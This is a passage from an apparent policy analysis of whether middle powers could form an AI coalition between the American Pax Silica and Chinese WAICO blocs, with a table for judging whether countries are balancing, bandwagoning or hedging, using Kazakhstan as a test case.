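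Dye objects that this interest is not enough to hold a deeper alliance together. The Non-Aligned Movement's members shared a recent struggle against colonial rule, and the movement weakened as that memory faded and their economies diverged. A new group would include both former colonies and the countries that colonised them. European governments see binding treaties as a source of strength, whereas many governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America see them as a threat to their independence.

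The proposed members' interests conflict most clearly over Russia. It is an existential threat to Europe, but India and South Africa hold military exercises with it and trade with it in technology that has military uses. A European country that shared advanced AI with India would have to worry that it might reach Russia. Many of the proposed members also reject the label of middle power. France and Britain have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council, and India and Brazil want to be recognised as major powers.

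The membership of the two existing blocs adds to these doubts. Dye argues that a coalition would need at least India, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa to solve global problems. India has joined the American group, and Brazil and Indonesia have joined the Chinese one. The European Union and India, which could together roughly meet the entry threshold of the proposed middle-power agreement on superintelligence, have both signed the Pax Silica declaration. Canada itself attended the first Pax Silica summit as a guest. These ties would not legally prevent a third group from forming, but governments with something to lose in an existing bloc will be more cautious about starting another.

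Since Carney's speech, the work on AI has mostly been proposals. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recommends small groups of countries whose industries complement each other. Its example is chip parts that use light instead of electricity, for which French, Israeli, American and Swedish companies each supply a different component. Small groups should be easier to organise than one large alliance, and their members don't have to agree about Russia. But the group in this example includes an American company, and Israel and Sweden are both in Pax Silica, so it would do little to balance against the United States.

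Liu also describes one middle power using a chokepoint against another. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea, which responded by developing its own suppliers. Any coalition that relied on both countries to withhold supplies from the United States would have to overcome that history.

Middle powers may be getting more interested in cooperating with each other. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) says they increasingly see the need to, and urges Britain to help. But Britain is a founding signatory of Pax Silica and depends heavily on the United States for its security, so it is better placed to coordinate requests to Washington than resistance to it.

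### What would count as taking sides?

Joining a group whose rules are voluntary requires very little of a country, so it is weak evidence of what the country would do under pressure. Actions that require a country to give something up would be better evidence, and the table gives examples.

| Observation | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Suppliers withhold chips or machines from the United States, or supply them to China, in order to limit American power | Balancing |
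| A country gives up valuable Chinese business to strengthen the American side | Bandwagoning |
| A country drops one bloc, or changes sides, after the other makes it a better offer | Sale of support |
| A country stays in both blocs and avoids any commitment that would seriously anger either | Hedging |
| A country refuses to join either bloc or to help one against the other | Staying out |

By this standard, Kazakhstan is hedging. Most of the founding members of Pax Silica were already American allies or close partners, so their joining is better evidence of old alliances than of how countries respond to an AI lead. The countries that joined in 2026 may be bandwagoning, but until they give something up for it, they could equally be collecting benefits while they wait to see who wins. There is little sign of balancing. Russia and China cooperate for many reasons that predate AI, and most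 other WAICO members have given China nothing that would help it catch up.

A country's motives can make the labels "bandwagoning" and "balancing" misleading. The Philippines may have joined the American group because it fears China's claims in the South China Sea. If the United States is the leader, joining it counts as bandwagoning, but under Walt's threat-based definition it would be balancing against China.

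Even an expensive choice of technology wouldn't show whether a country would fight. A government might ban Chinese equipment from its networks and still refuse to send ships to defend Taiwan. But suppliers could weaken the leader without fighting, by withholding inputs. Pax Silica could reduce that danger for the United States because it gives suppliers more to lose from a break with Washington. It also encourages new sources of supply, which would weaken the chokepoints of friendly countries as well as China's.

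The dispute over Kazakhstan may provide the first clear test. If Kazakhstan leaves WAICO in return for new American investment, it will have sold its support. If it leaves without new investment, the threat alone will have been enough. If it participates fully in both groups and the United States does nothing, other countries will learn that they can do the same.
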